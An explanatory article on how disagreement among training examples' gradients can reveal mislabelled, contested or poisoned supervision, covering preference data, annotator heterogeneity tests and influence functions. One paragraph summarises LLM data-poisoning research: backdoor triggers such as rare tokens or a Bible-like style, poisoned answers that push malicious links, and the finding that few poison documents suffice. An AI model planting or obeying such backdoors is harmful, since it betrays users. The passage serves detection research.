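# Disagreement among training examples' gradients as a sign of conflicting supervision

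## What does it mean for training examples' gradients to disagree?

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters using examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the output the network should learn to give. The loss on an example measures how far the network's output is from the label, and training changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the average loss.

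A training step that lowers the loss on one example may raise it on another. Researchers have studied these conflicts partly to explain why networks learn general patterns when they could instead memorize each example, and partly to find examples with mistaken, contested or malicious labels.

### Gradients, their mean and their spread

The per-example gradient, gᵢ for example i, is a vector with one entry per network parameter. It points in the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss on that example fastest. Its length is the norm, ‖gᵢ‖. If the norm is large, a small parameter change in that direction would change the loss on the example a lot.

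Training moves the opposite way, along the average of these arrows. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, write the standard procedure, gradient descent, as

w_new = w − η ḡ, where ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here w stands for the parameters, m for the number of examples, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number. They point out that this averaging step is the only place in gradient descent where examples interact.

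The inner product of two gradients, gᵢ · gⱼ, is the sum of their entrywise products. A small step of −η gᵢ, where η is the step size, changes the loss on example j by roughly −η gᵢ · gⱼ, so a step that helps i also helps j if the inner product is positive and harms j if it is negative. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes stiffness, a measure that Stanislav Fort and colleagues based on this product. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both norms to remove the effect of length, and runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for right angles, to 1 for the same direction.

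Gradient conflict can mean either that two examples' gradients have a negative inner product or that the network's actual update would raise an example's loss. Under plain gradient descent, the second happens when gⱼ · ḡ is negative, where gⱼ is the example's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient.

Gradient spread describes the whole collection. Subtract the mean from every gradient, and the covariance matrix records how the deviations vary together:

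C = average of (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ

For a network with a million parameters, the covariance matrix of the gradients has a trillion entries, so researchers reduce it to something smaller. The simplest choice is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a trace as a single number for total variability of direction. However, a trace cannot show whether the variation lies along one direction or a thousand.

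### From a label to a gradient

For a yes-or-no label the gradient has a simple form. Let the network compute a score s, and let the logistic function turn it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the label y is 1. The usual loss is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. In both cases the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, and the chain rule gives

g = (p − y) ∇s

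where ∇s is the gradient of the score, the parameter change that would raise the score fastest. The label enters only through the factor p − y. Two opposite labels on the same input therefore always produce gradients with a cosine similarity of exactly −1, whatever the state of the network, and the label that the network considered less likely produces the longer one. With more than two classes the same pattern holds: in Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, the gradient for a network's last layer is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, multiplied by the features that the earlier layers computed.

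Preference data have this form too. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, A and B, and a label that records which one an annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, sets the probability that A wins to the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. In their method, DPO, the score is

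s = β [log π(A)/π_ref(A) − log π(B)/π_ref(B)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref the probability under a fixed reference model, and β a constant. The reference terms do not depend on the parameters, so ∇s is β times the gradient of log π(A) minus the gradient of log π(B). Rafailov and colleagues write the DPO gradient with the winning response first, as a weight times a difference of two such gradients, and the weight is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. Write y = 1 for a vote for A and y = 0 for a vote for B, and both cases reduce to (p − y) ∇s.

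### Nine votes against one

Suppose that nine of ten annotators prefer A, one prefers B, and the model already predicts A with probability 0.9. In units where ∇s has length 1, each vote for A gives a gradient of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the vote for B gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The nine small gradients cancel the large one, so the mean is zero and gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. The variance is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09.

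The model has reached the best prediction available for these votes, and the gradients still conflict. Chatterjee and Zielinski explain that, in general, when the mean gradient is zero, either an example's loss cannot fall any further or lowering it raises the loss on other examples.

When an untrained model predicts 0.5, nine of the gradients are −0.5 and the tenth is 0.5. Their mean is −0.4, but their variance is again 0.09. All ten examples share one prediction, so the variance of the gradients equals the variance of the labels, 0.9 × 0.1. Training on this pair therefore brings the mean gradient to zero without changing the variance, as long as the length of ∇s stays the same.

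How the dataset stores the votes determines whether that spread is visible. Many pipelines keep only the majority choice. Others merge the votes into a soft label equal to the vote share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this for four preference datasets, counting a tie as half a vote for each side.

| Stored form of the ten votes | Gradients at p = 0.9 | Mean | Variance |
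|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate labels | nine of −0.1, one of 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| One soft label of 0.9 | one of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One majority label for A | one of −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Soft labels and majority labels both remove the conflict from the gradients, but a soft label preserves the training target, while a majority label pushes the model towards certainty.

### Four sources of conflict

The arithmetic is the same whatever led the tenth annotator to choose B. The right response to the conflict depends heavily on the reason.

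An example's gradient may disagree with the others because the labeller made a random mistake, such as misreading the question or choosing the wrong option by accident. Most experiments on label noise imitate this case. For example, Bathula and Joshi replaced up to 60% of the labels in image datasets with random wrong ones, though they also used a dataset with real human errors. Preference data contains mistakes too. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched a public preference dataset for similar contexts with conflicting target behaviours. The contradictions they confirmed opposed the model's update more often than clean records did.

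Annotators can also have lasting differences without anyone making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per response pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as the complexity or length of a response, or a prompt that allowed several readings. In one example, annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The researchers categorized a sample of disagreements themselves and agreed only moderately, so the share attributed to these factors is approximate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the common practice of treating every minority vote as noise.

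Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot separate annotators' mistakes from lasting differences between annotators, because the choices reveal only the average preference. For example, a nine-to-one split fits a population in which every annotator picks A 90% of the time, one in which 90% of annotators always pick A and 10% always pick B, or one in which 80% always pick A and the rest have no preference and toss a coin. In all three populations, two different annotators disagree 18% of the time.

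Asking the same annotator the question again distinguishes the three populations. The two answers differ 18% of the time in the population with occasional slips, 10% of the time in the one with coin-tossers, and never in the one with fixed opinions. The proof assumes that the repeat answer is independent of the first, given the annotator's opinion. An annotator who remembers the first answer would look more consistent than these rates imply. Gradients of anonymous votes can't replace the repeat question, because each gradient depends only on the vote, the pair and the model.

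In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or alters training examples so that the model misbehaves. Often the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the input, and this learned misbehaviour is called a backdoor. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the trigger may be a rare token or a Bible-like style, and the poisoned answer ends with an invitation to click a malicious link. Poisoned examples can be very scarce. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needed hardly changed. The poisoned share of the data therefore shrinks about fortyfold from the smallest dataset to the largest, and the poisoned documents' share of the mean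 gradient should shrink with it.

Finally, a dataset may contain groups of examples that need different behaviour. A question about drug doses, for example, may call for one answer to a nurse and another to a child. If the input identifies the group, every label can be correct and one network can learn both behaviours, although the gradients may still disagree wherever the two behaviours use the same parameters. If the input doesn't identify the group, the same input appears with incompatible labels. Only this second case is conflicting supervision in the strict sense, which means that the examples' labels prescribe incompatible outputs for the same or similar inputs.

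### Four meanings of spread

Papers that report the variance or dispersion of gradients may be measuring any of four things, and the similar names invite confusion.

Spread across examples is how much the gradients of different examples vary when the network is fixed at one moment. Bathula and Joshi measure it by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the gradients vary. They divide the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the amounts of variation along its main directions) by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting shares, and take the exponential. The peak effective rank rose from 28.9 with clean labels to 97.1 with 60% of labels corrupted. In each noisy run, the effective rank fell again once the network had memorised the wrong labels, so the result depends on when it is measured. As a control, they compared wrongly labelled examples with hard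 images that had correct labels, and the wrongly labelled examples contributed far more to the rank.

Each of the other three quantities describes a single example. *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) measures how one image's gradients vary across saved checkpoints of a training run. These are gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels, not of the loss with respect to the parameters. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) takes the variance of one example's gradient norm across an ensemble of five fine-tuned models and uses it as a measure of model uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues arrange one example's gradient as a matrix and measure how evenly its size is spread across the matrix's singular directions, the independent directions into which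 any matrix decomposes.

Conflicting supervision is a relation between examples, so only the spread of gradients across examples addresses it directly. The single-example scores never compare one example's gradient with another's. They may still correlate with bad labels, but that has to be tested. In the nine-to-one case, all ten votes share the same ∇s, so all of the variance comes from the labels. Across a whole dataset, however, ∇s differs from input to input, so the covariance mixes differences between labels with differences between inputs.

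### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

Interest in gradient alignment grew out of the question of why networks learn general patterns from real labels when they can also fit random labels perfectly. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that this happens because similar examples have similar gradients. When the gradients are summed, directions that many examples share become stronger than directions peculiar to one example. Parameters change fastest along the strong directions, so training favours changes that help many examples at once.

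His smallest illustration has two examples, a and b. Each gradient has its own part and a part common to both, so the sum is g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1, with the shared part counted twice. With m gradients of equal length, the squared norm of the sum is m² times that of a single gradient if all are identical, and m times if all are at right angles. The loss therefore falls up to m times faster when the gradients agree than when they are at right angles.

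Label noise should make gradients less aligned and slow training. Chatterjee shuffled the labels on 25% to 100% of a set of handwritten digits. Training slowed, and the model learned the untouched examples faster than the corrupted ones. He inferred alignment from the slope of the loss curve, assuming that individual gradients start out the same length. When he sampled actual gradients (400 examples, 600 weights), the contrast between clean and corrupted examples was visible at 25% and 50% noise but weak at 75%.

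An intervention gave stronger evidence. For each parameter, he clipped the most extreme per-example gradient values in every batch of 100, which suppresses directions that only a few examples support. When he clipped two or more values at each end, training accuracy no longer exceeded the share of correct labels, so the network had largely stopped memorising the wrong ones.

Chatterjee and Zielinski later measured alignment with coherence, the squared norm of the mean gradient divided by the mean squared norm of the individual gradients. Multiplying coherence by the sample size estimates how many examples a typical example helps in one step, counting itself. In a sample of 50,000, each real photograph helped tens of others during training, while each image of pure noise helped only one or two. With an older network design, however, the estimate for noise images reached 40. The first layer's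 gradients were still almost at right angles, but high coherence in later layers hid this in the average, and they call their whole-network measure "a blunt instrument".

Networks also don't always learn clean labels before wrong ones. On arithmetic tasks with 5% or 20% wrong labels, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports higher accuracy on the wrong labels than on the clean ones after the first epoch of full-batch training. The first few updates can lower the loss more per wrong label than per clean one, and the clean structure dominates only later.

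## Can spread alone prove that labels conflict?

Per-example gradients vary even when every label is right, so a large spread means little without knowing how much spread to expect. For models that assign probabilities to labels, statistical theory gives the exact amount, and under a test from 1982, a departure from it is evidence against the model. The test can reveal hidden differences between people in many kinds of data, but it reveals almost nothing about those differences when each example has only one yes-or-no label. The most effective remedy is to record who gave each label.

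### How much spread to expect

Let the loss on an example be ℓ = −log f, where f is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters makes its probabilities match the true ones. The Hessian of the loss, ∇²ℓ, is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The relation between curvature and spread takes only a few lines, which Hahn, Newey and Smith (2011) set out in *Tests for Neglected Heterogeneity in Moment Condition Models*. Differentiating −log f twice gives

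∇²ℓ = g gᵀ − ∇²f / f

where g is the per-example gradient. Now average over labels drawn with the model's own probabilities. Weighting the last term by f cancels the f underneath, which leaves the sum of ∇²f over all possible labels. That sum is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 at every setting of the parameters. The average of g gᵀ therefore equals the average Hessian. At the optimum the mean gradient is zero, so the average of g gᵀ is also the gradient covariance C, and

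C = average of ∇²ℓ

This is the information matrix equality. Its derivation assumes that labels are drawn from the model, so it holds for real data only if the model is right. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, used the equality to test whether a model is right. The test fits the model, computes both matrices, and rejects the model if they differ by more than sampling error can explain.

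For example, suppose a model treats each person's measurement y as normally distributed around a common value w with variance 1. Up to a constant, the loss is (y − w)²/2, so the gradient is w − y and the curvature is 1. If everyone shares the same value, the measurements have variance 1, and the gradients' variance equals the curvature. If people's true values differ with variance v, the measurements have variance 1 + v, and the gradients' variance exceeds the curvature by v. But a noisier instrument would produce the same excess, so a rejection shows only that the model is wrong somewhere.

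For a model with q parameters, the two matrices have q(q + 1)/2 distinct entries to compare, about half a trillion for a network with a million parameters. Later versions of the test compare summaries of the matrices instead. For example, if C equals the average Hessian H, then the trace of H⁻¹C is q. The tests in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) build on this kind of summary and check only one or two numbers, however large the model.

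### Excess spread as a sign of hidden differences

Chesher (1984), in *Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity*, gave White's test a more specific meaning. He wanted to detect parameters that vary between individuals when the model assumes a single value for everyone. He used a score test, which checks whether the likelihood of the data would rise if a quantity fixed at zero were increased slightly. When he applied it to the variance of the parameters, he obtained White's test.

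With a single parameter the reason is easy to see. Let each individual's parameter be w plus a personal deviation with mean zero and a small variance v. The probability of an observation, averaged over individuals, is then roughly

f + (v/2) f″

because the first-order effects of positive and negative deviations cancel. The log-likelihood therefore changes at the rate ½ f″/f as v grows from zero. By the identity above, f″/f is the squared gradient minus the curvature. If squared gradients exceed curvature on average, the data become more probable once individuals may differ, whatever the distribution of their differences.

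Gu (2014) adds two refinements in *Neyman's C(α) Test for Unobserved Heterogeneity*. A variance cannot be negative, so only excess spread is evidence of heterogeneity, and a test that ignores shortfalls has more power. Small differences also take a lot of data to detect because first-order effects cancel. The smallest detectable standard deviation between individuals shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, while the smallest detectable ordinary effect shrinks with the square root, so detecting differences half as large takes about sixteen times as much data instead of four.

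If this carried over to preference labels, someone auditing training data could subtract the Hessian from the gradient covariance to measure how much the annotators differ from each other, without knowing who they were.

### A single label has only a mean

It does not carry over. Take a yes-or-no label y and a model that predicts p for y = 1, and treat the score s behind p as the only parameter. The gradient is p − y, as before, and the curvature is p(1 − p), whichever label the annotator chose. The excess for one label is

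(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

Both cases are quick to check. If y = 1, the left side is (1 − p)² − p(1 − p), which equals (1 − p)(1 − 2p). If y = 0, it is p² − p(1 − p), which equals −p(1 − 2p).

The right side is a constant times the prediction error. Fitting the model makes the average error zero, so the average excess is zero too. This holds whether the annotators all label by coin toss, split into two opposing camps, or are any mixture of the two. In the nine-to-one vote, the gradients had a variance of 0.09 when the model predicted 0.9. The curvature there is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09. The spread that seemed to come from the dissenting voter is therefore exactly what a correct model would produce if the annotators all agreed but were slightly erratic.

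A label that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its mean determines its variance. The measurement example avoided this problem because a measurement can take many values, and its variance can change while its mean stays the same. Even if annotators differ in how likely they are to answer 1, a single vote from a randomly chosen annotator has the same distribution as a toss of one coin with their average bias. Gu's theory has to exclude this case by assuming that the second-order score, the f″/f term, is not a linear function of the ordinary gradient, which it always is for a single binary label.

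More answer options do not help as long as each example has one label. Write the label as a vector e with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, and the predictions as a vector p. The gradient with respect to the class scores is p − e, and the Hessian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the entries of p on its diagonal. Since e has a single 1, eeᵀ is the same matrix as diag(e), and the excess becomes

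(e − p)(e − p)ᵀ − diag(p) + ppᵀ = diag(e − p) − (e − p)pᵀ − p(e − p)ᵀ

Every term on the right is linear in e − p, so once the average label matches the average prediction, nothing remains.

### What remains across inputs

Real models share parameters across inputs, so the test keeps some power. In *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana derive the test for a standard model of choice in which each class score is a weighted sum of input features z. They find that the test cannot be computed if the only feature is a constant, because the excess is then zero in every sample. The same happens if the features only sort the examples into categories, each with its own fitted probabilities. The test works once at least one feature varies continuously, and it then checks whether the excess spread is related to the features.

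For a yes-or-no label, the test checks the average of (1 − 2p)(y − p) zzᵀ. Fitting the model forces the average of (y − p)z to zero but does not constrain the average of y − p weighted by products of features, such as the entries of zzᵀ. The test therefore checks for prediction errors that follow a nonlinear pattern in the features that the model could not fit. It is still a test of the mean, but of the mean label at each input.

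Hidden groups of annotators can produce a voting curve that a logistic model with a single weight doesn't fit. Suppose that z measures how much longer answer A is than answer B. Half of the annotators ignore length and choose A 50% of the time, while the other half choose A with log-odds of 2z. At z = 1, the second half choose A 88% of the time, so the overall rate is 69%. At z = 3, they choose A nearly 100% of the time, and the overall rate is about 75%. It can't go higher, because the first half stay at 50%. A logistic model with a single weight on z that matches the 69% at z = 1 predicts 92% at z = 3, and its errors at large z would reveal the two groups.

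A flexible network can learn a curve that flattens at 75%. Its errors then average zero at every z, and the excess spread disappears. The same curve would also fit a single population whose votes become no more reliable beyond a certain difference in length. The assumption that each person follows a logistic curve without a plateau made the groups detectable, and that assumption is not built into a network.

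Where the assumption is credible, the test can detect hidden groups. Amengual and colleagues simulated samples of 125, 500 and 2,000 choices in which one feature had different effects in two equally large subgroups, and the test rejected the single-group model more often as the samples grew. They also found that one common version of the test rejects correct models far too often if its thresholds come from large-sample theory. Setting the thresholds by simulating fresh data from the fitted model gave nearly accurate error rates, but this takes much more compute for a model that needs days to train than for one with a dozen weights.

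### Ten votes from the same annotator

Now suppose each annotator labels ten comparisons that are equivalent to the model: it predicts 0.5 for all of them, and ∇s is the same vector, of length 1. In one population, half of the annotators always choose A and half always choose B. In another, everyone tosses a coin for each comparison. Either way, half of the per-label gradients are −0.5 along ∇s and half are 0.5, with a variance of 0.25, so no statistic that treats the labels one at a time can distinguish the two populations.

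Summing the gradients by annotator distinguishes camps from coin-flippers. Each member of a camp contributes ten identical gradients, so the sums are −5 or 5 and their variance is 25. A coin-flipper's ten gradients mostly cancel, and the variance of the sums is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

In general, let annotator i choose A with probability pᵢ, let p be the average of these probabilities, and let each annotator cast k votes. Two votes from the same person have a covariance equal to the variance of pᵢ across people, which gives

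variance of the sums = k p(1 − p) + k(k − 1) Var(pᵢ)

The first term is the curvature summed over an annotator's k votes. The second is the excess, which measures the variation between individuals described in Chesher's argument. When each annotator casts only one vote, k − 1 is zero and the excess disappears, which is the earlier negative result. Two votes per annotator are enough to make the excess visible.

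| Population | Variance of single gradients | Variance of sums of ten | Two votes by one person differ | Votes by two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 0.25 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 0.25 | 10.6 | 32% | 50% |
| Half always choose A, half never | 0.25 | 25 | 0% | 50% |

The contrast does not require many annotators. Ten votes cast by coin flip all agree about once in 500 tries, so a handful of unanimous annotators would rule out the first row. Tests of students' skills use the same kind of grouping. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari treat a student's answers to 15 fraction problems as one observation, and in simulations their tests had good power to detect when a model left out a skill.

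A large variance of sums shows that annotators differ persistently, but the cause may be something other than values, such as different readings of the instructions. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer would seem to prefer A consistently if A always appeared on the left, but would seem to choose at random if the display order was random.

### Anonymous preference data

The same obstacle appears in the theory of preference learning. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) models annotators who belong to different types, each with its own reward for every response. It proves that when votes are anonymous, no M-estimator can consistently recover the variance across types in the reward difference between two responses. An M-estimator is any method that chooses its answer by minimising a sum of losses, one per data point, which describes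 nearly all of machine learning.

Each term of the sum contains one vote, so its average over annotators depends on the population only through the share who vote each way. Two populations with the same vote shares on every comparison therefore produce the same total loss for every candidate answer, and so the same minimiser, even if preferences vary widely in one and not at all in the other. More data only brings the method closer to that same minimiser.

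The result covers only M-estimators, but other methods have little room to avoid it. For a single comparison, Saravanan and colleagues show that if two populations produce the same anonymous votes, any test for telling them apart errs at least half the time on one of them. Shirali and colleagues allow that extra assumptions might let an algorithm find annotator types in anonymous data. The conclusion drawn from the curve that flattened at 75% relied on such an assumption, the logistic one, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

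As a remedy, Shirali and colleagues link two judgements by the same person. They train a second model on such pairs to predict the probability that one person gives both of two specified votes, and then evaluate it with the same comparison in both places. Let J₁ be the probability that a person chooses A both times, and J₂ the probability of choosing A the first time and B the second. Then J₁ + J₂ is the overall share of votes for A, and

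J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the variance of pᵢ. For the two camps it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and for the coin-flippers 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The linked judgements may concern different comparisons, which makes the data easier to collect, but the estimate then relies on the second model to generalise to repeated comparisons. A final step converts the variance of probabilities into a variance of rewards by dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward difference. This approximation is good only when people differ slightly. For the two camps it gives a variance of 4, although annotators who always give the same answer would have infinitely large reward differences. The correction still helped in a synthetic test with three user types, where ordinary DPO favoured a compromise and the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward.

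### Why more votes from strangers are not enough

Many preference datasets have several votes on each comparison, but if each vote comes from a different, unidentified person, we can't use them to tell opposed camps from random voting. With a hundred strangers, the number of votes for A follows the same binomial distribution whether they belong to the opposed camps or toss coins. More votes only give a more precise estimate of the average, which is the same in both cases.

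Asking the same person again does help, as the nine-to-one vote showed. Saravanan and colleagues take the rate at which different people disagree and subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. They prove that the difference is half of what they call persistent disagreement, which is 4 Var(pᵢ) in the notation used here. In the table, this difference runs from zero for the coin-flippers to 50 percentage points for the camps. If each person votes only once, we can measure only the first rate.

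If a dataset has one vote per comparison and the model predicts 0.5 for all of them, people may be divided on every comparison, or they may agree on each one while the model fails to predict which option they prefer. A second vote on each comparison, even from a different person, can distinguish these cases, because two people would often disagree in the first case and agree in the second. Repeat votes can thus prove that labels on the same input conflict, even with no record of who cast them, but counting the votes is enough to show this without gradients. Without that record, repeat votes can't show whether the conflict would remain if the same people voted again.

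Even linked repeats cannot distinguish an annotator who has no preference and picks at random when forced to choose from one who has a weak preference and answers erratically. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain reveals the share of annotators with no preference, and that full identification requires both abstention and linked repeats. They simulated questions with 512 anonymous votes each and up to 64 repeat pairs. A rule that used the votes and the repeats could recognise lasting disagreement but misclassified the questions on which many annotators had no preference. Adding answers from an interface with an abstain option fixed this.

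Estimating persistent disagreement for a single comparison takes many votes. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and under worst-case bounds, estimating it to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes roughly 900 repeat pairs and 3,500 single votes. Real samples would usually need fewer, and pooling similar comparisons, as in the ten-vote example, reduces the number needed from each.

The missing information can change which response or model ranks first. Suppose 60% of users prefer A with a score difference of 2, and 40% prefer B with a difference of 6. A wins about 53% of the votes, but the average difference favours B by 1.2. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many repeats per user and task it takes to rank models by average utility. The required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest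 gap in average utility between two models, and one of their methods uses a constant number on average. Existing datasets tend to have fewer repeats than this. They cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, and a user's votes may all be on different comparisons.

### Does the equality hold in deep networks?

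So far we have assumed that the model is at its optimum and that its probabilities match the vote shares. Trained networks often meet neither condition, and the spread can then look too large or too small for reasons unrelated to the annotators.

In the nine-to-one vote, for example, the variance of the ten gradients is 0.09 whatever the model predicts, but the curvature p(1 − p) changes with the prediction. If training stops when the model predicts 0.7, the curvature is 0.21, and the variance is less than half of that. If the model is overconfident and predicts 0.95, the curvature is 0.0475, and the variance is almost twice that. An analyst who expected the two to be equal would diagnose hidden camps in the second case, even though the mismatch comes only from the model's poor calibration.

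A network that memorises its training labels can have far less gradient spread than the equality predicts, even when many similar inputs have contradictory labels, because it uses incidental features to fit each label separately. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.99 to a label, right or wrong. The squared gradient with respect to the score is then 0.0001, and the curvature is 0.0099, which is 99 times as large. Opposite labels on exactly the same input are an exception, because no network can fit both.

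Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that each training input usually has one fixed label. To match such data exactly, a classifier would have to give that label a probability of 1, which it can approach only as its weights grow without limit. The equality therefore does not hold exactly at any finite weights.

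They also measured how far off it is. For networks trained on image data, they computed the gradient covariance within single fully connected layers and compared it with the Hessian along the 1,000 directions of greatest curvature. They fitted the relation

spread along a direction ∝ (curvature along that direction)^γ

The information matrix equality implies an exponent of γ = 1. The equality should hold for cross-entropy, which is a −log f loss, but the fitted exponent there exceeded 1 and reached about 1.4. With squared error the exponent was close to 1, but an exponent of 1 only makes the two quantities proportional, while the equality requires them to be equal.

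An exponent of 1.4 is a large departure, because a direction with 100 times the curvature of another would have about 630 times the spread, rather than the 100 times predicted by the equality. Yet these networks had learned to classify ordinary images, with no planted conflict between labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the geometry of the loss, which on each example curves mainly in one direction. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the strongest curvature are also the ones best aligned with the network's steepest overall directions. When they gave all examples the same leading curvature, the exponent fell towards 1. The exponent also varied with the layer, batch size and learning rate, so no universal correction would restore the equality as a baseline.

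Still, the two matrices are clearly related. For a network trained on small photographs, the main directions of spread lined up with the main directions of curvature much more closely than those of a randomly rotated copy of the same covariance matrix did. That alignment can give an optimiser a rough guide to curvature, but a test for hidden heterogeneity also needs the sizes to match.

The formal tests of Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari also assume a strict minimum and positive definite matrices, so no direction can have zero curvature or zero spread. But the gradients of m training examples span at most m dimensions. A network with more parameters than examples therefore always has directions with zero spread, which violates the assumption, and H⁻¹C or its inverse may not exist.

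Summing gradients by annotator can avoid the need for the Hessian. If several people have voted on each comparison, an analyst can shuffle the annotators' names among the votes on that comparison, recompute the sums, and see whether their variance falls. It would drop from 25 to about 2.5 for the two camps and hardly change for the coin-flippers. The shuffled data provide the baseline, so the test doesn't require a calibrated model or a particular value of the exponent γ. The gradients should come from votes that the network has not trained on, because the gradients of memorised votes are close to zero.

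## How do influence scores use the spread of gradients?

The Hessian and the gradient covariance help to estimate how one training example affected a trained model, as well as to test whether a model is correct. An influence function estimates how some behaviour of the model, such as its loss on a test question, would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The calculation compares the training example's gradient with the gradient of that behaviour, after shrinking them along the directions in which the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters.

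### Reweighting one example

Suppose that training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over m examples, so the mean gradient is zero. Now add ε times the loss on example i, and let Δ be the small shift to the new minimum. There, the gradient of the average loss has grown from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, and the extra term contributes εgᵢ. The two must cancel, so

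HΔ + εgᵢ = 0, and therefore Δ = −ε H⁻¹gᵢ

This shift changes the loss on a test example by g_test · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence of i on the test loss = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/m, so it changes the test loss by about g_testᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/m. The formula comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

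The approximation can be very accurate, as in a vote of 900 to 100 for A over B on one preference pair. The fitted model predicts A with probability 0.9, a vote for B has a gradient of 0.9, and the curvature is 0.09. The formula predicts that removing one vote for B raises the loss on that vote by (0.81/0.09)/1,000 = 0.009, and refitting gives 0.00905. With a vote of 9 to 1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.9, but the true rise has no limit, because refitting on only the nine votes for A drives the predicted probability of A toward 1.

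Including the inverse Hessian can also change the sign of an influence score based on a plain inner product. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Since no pixel has a negative value, the gradients of any two 7s have a positive inner product, which suggests that every training 7 helps the model to recognise a test 7. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful. In a ten-digit version, they removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

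The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate this, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. Damping, the usual fix, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This may not be enough if the loss curves downwards somewhere, so *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) describes replacing H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature. The score then approximates a different kind of retraining, which starts from the trained model and penalises departures from its predictions.

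### Three practical methods

EK-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer. For one input to a simple layer, the weight gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. An earlier method, K-FAC, combines a small covariance matrix for each vector into an estimate of the layer's curvature that takes little compute to invert. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) explains that EK-FAC keeps the main directions of that estimate but remeasures the average squared gradient along each one. The curvature estimate is therefore a measure of gradient spread. *Brand New K-FACs* (2022) defines those gradients using labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so wrong labels in the dataset affect the estimate only through their effect on the trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence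 Functions* (2023) was the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, on language models with at least 810 million parameters.

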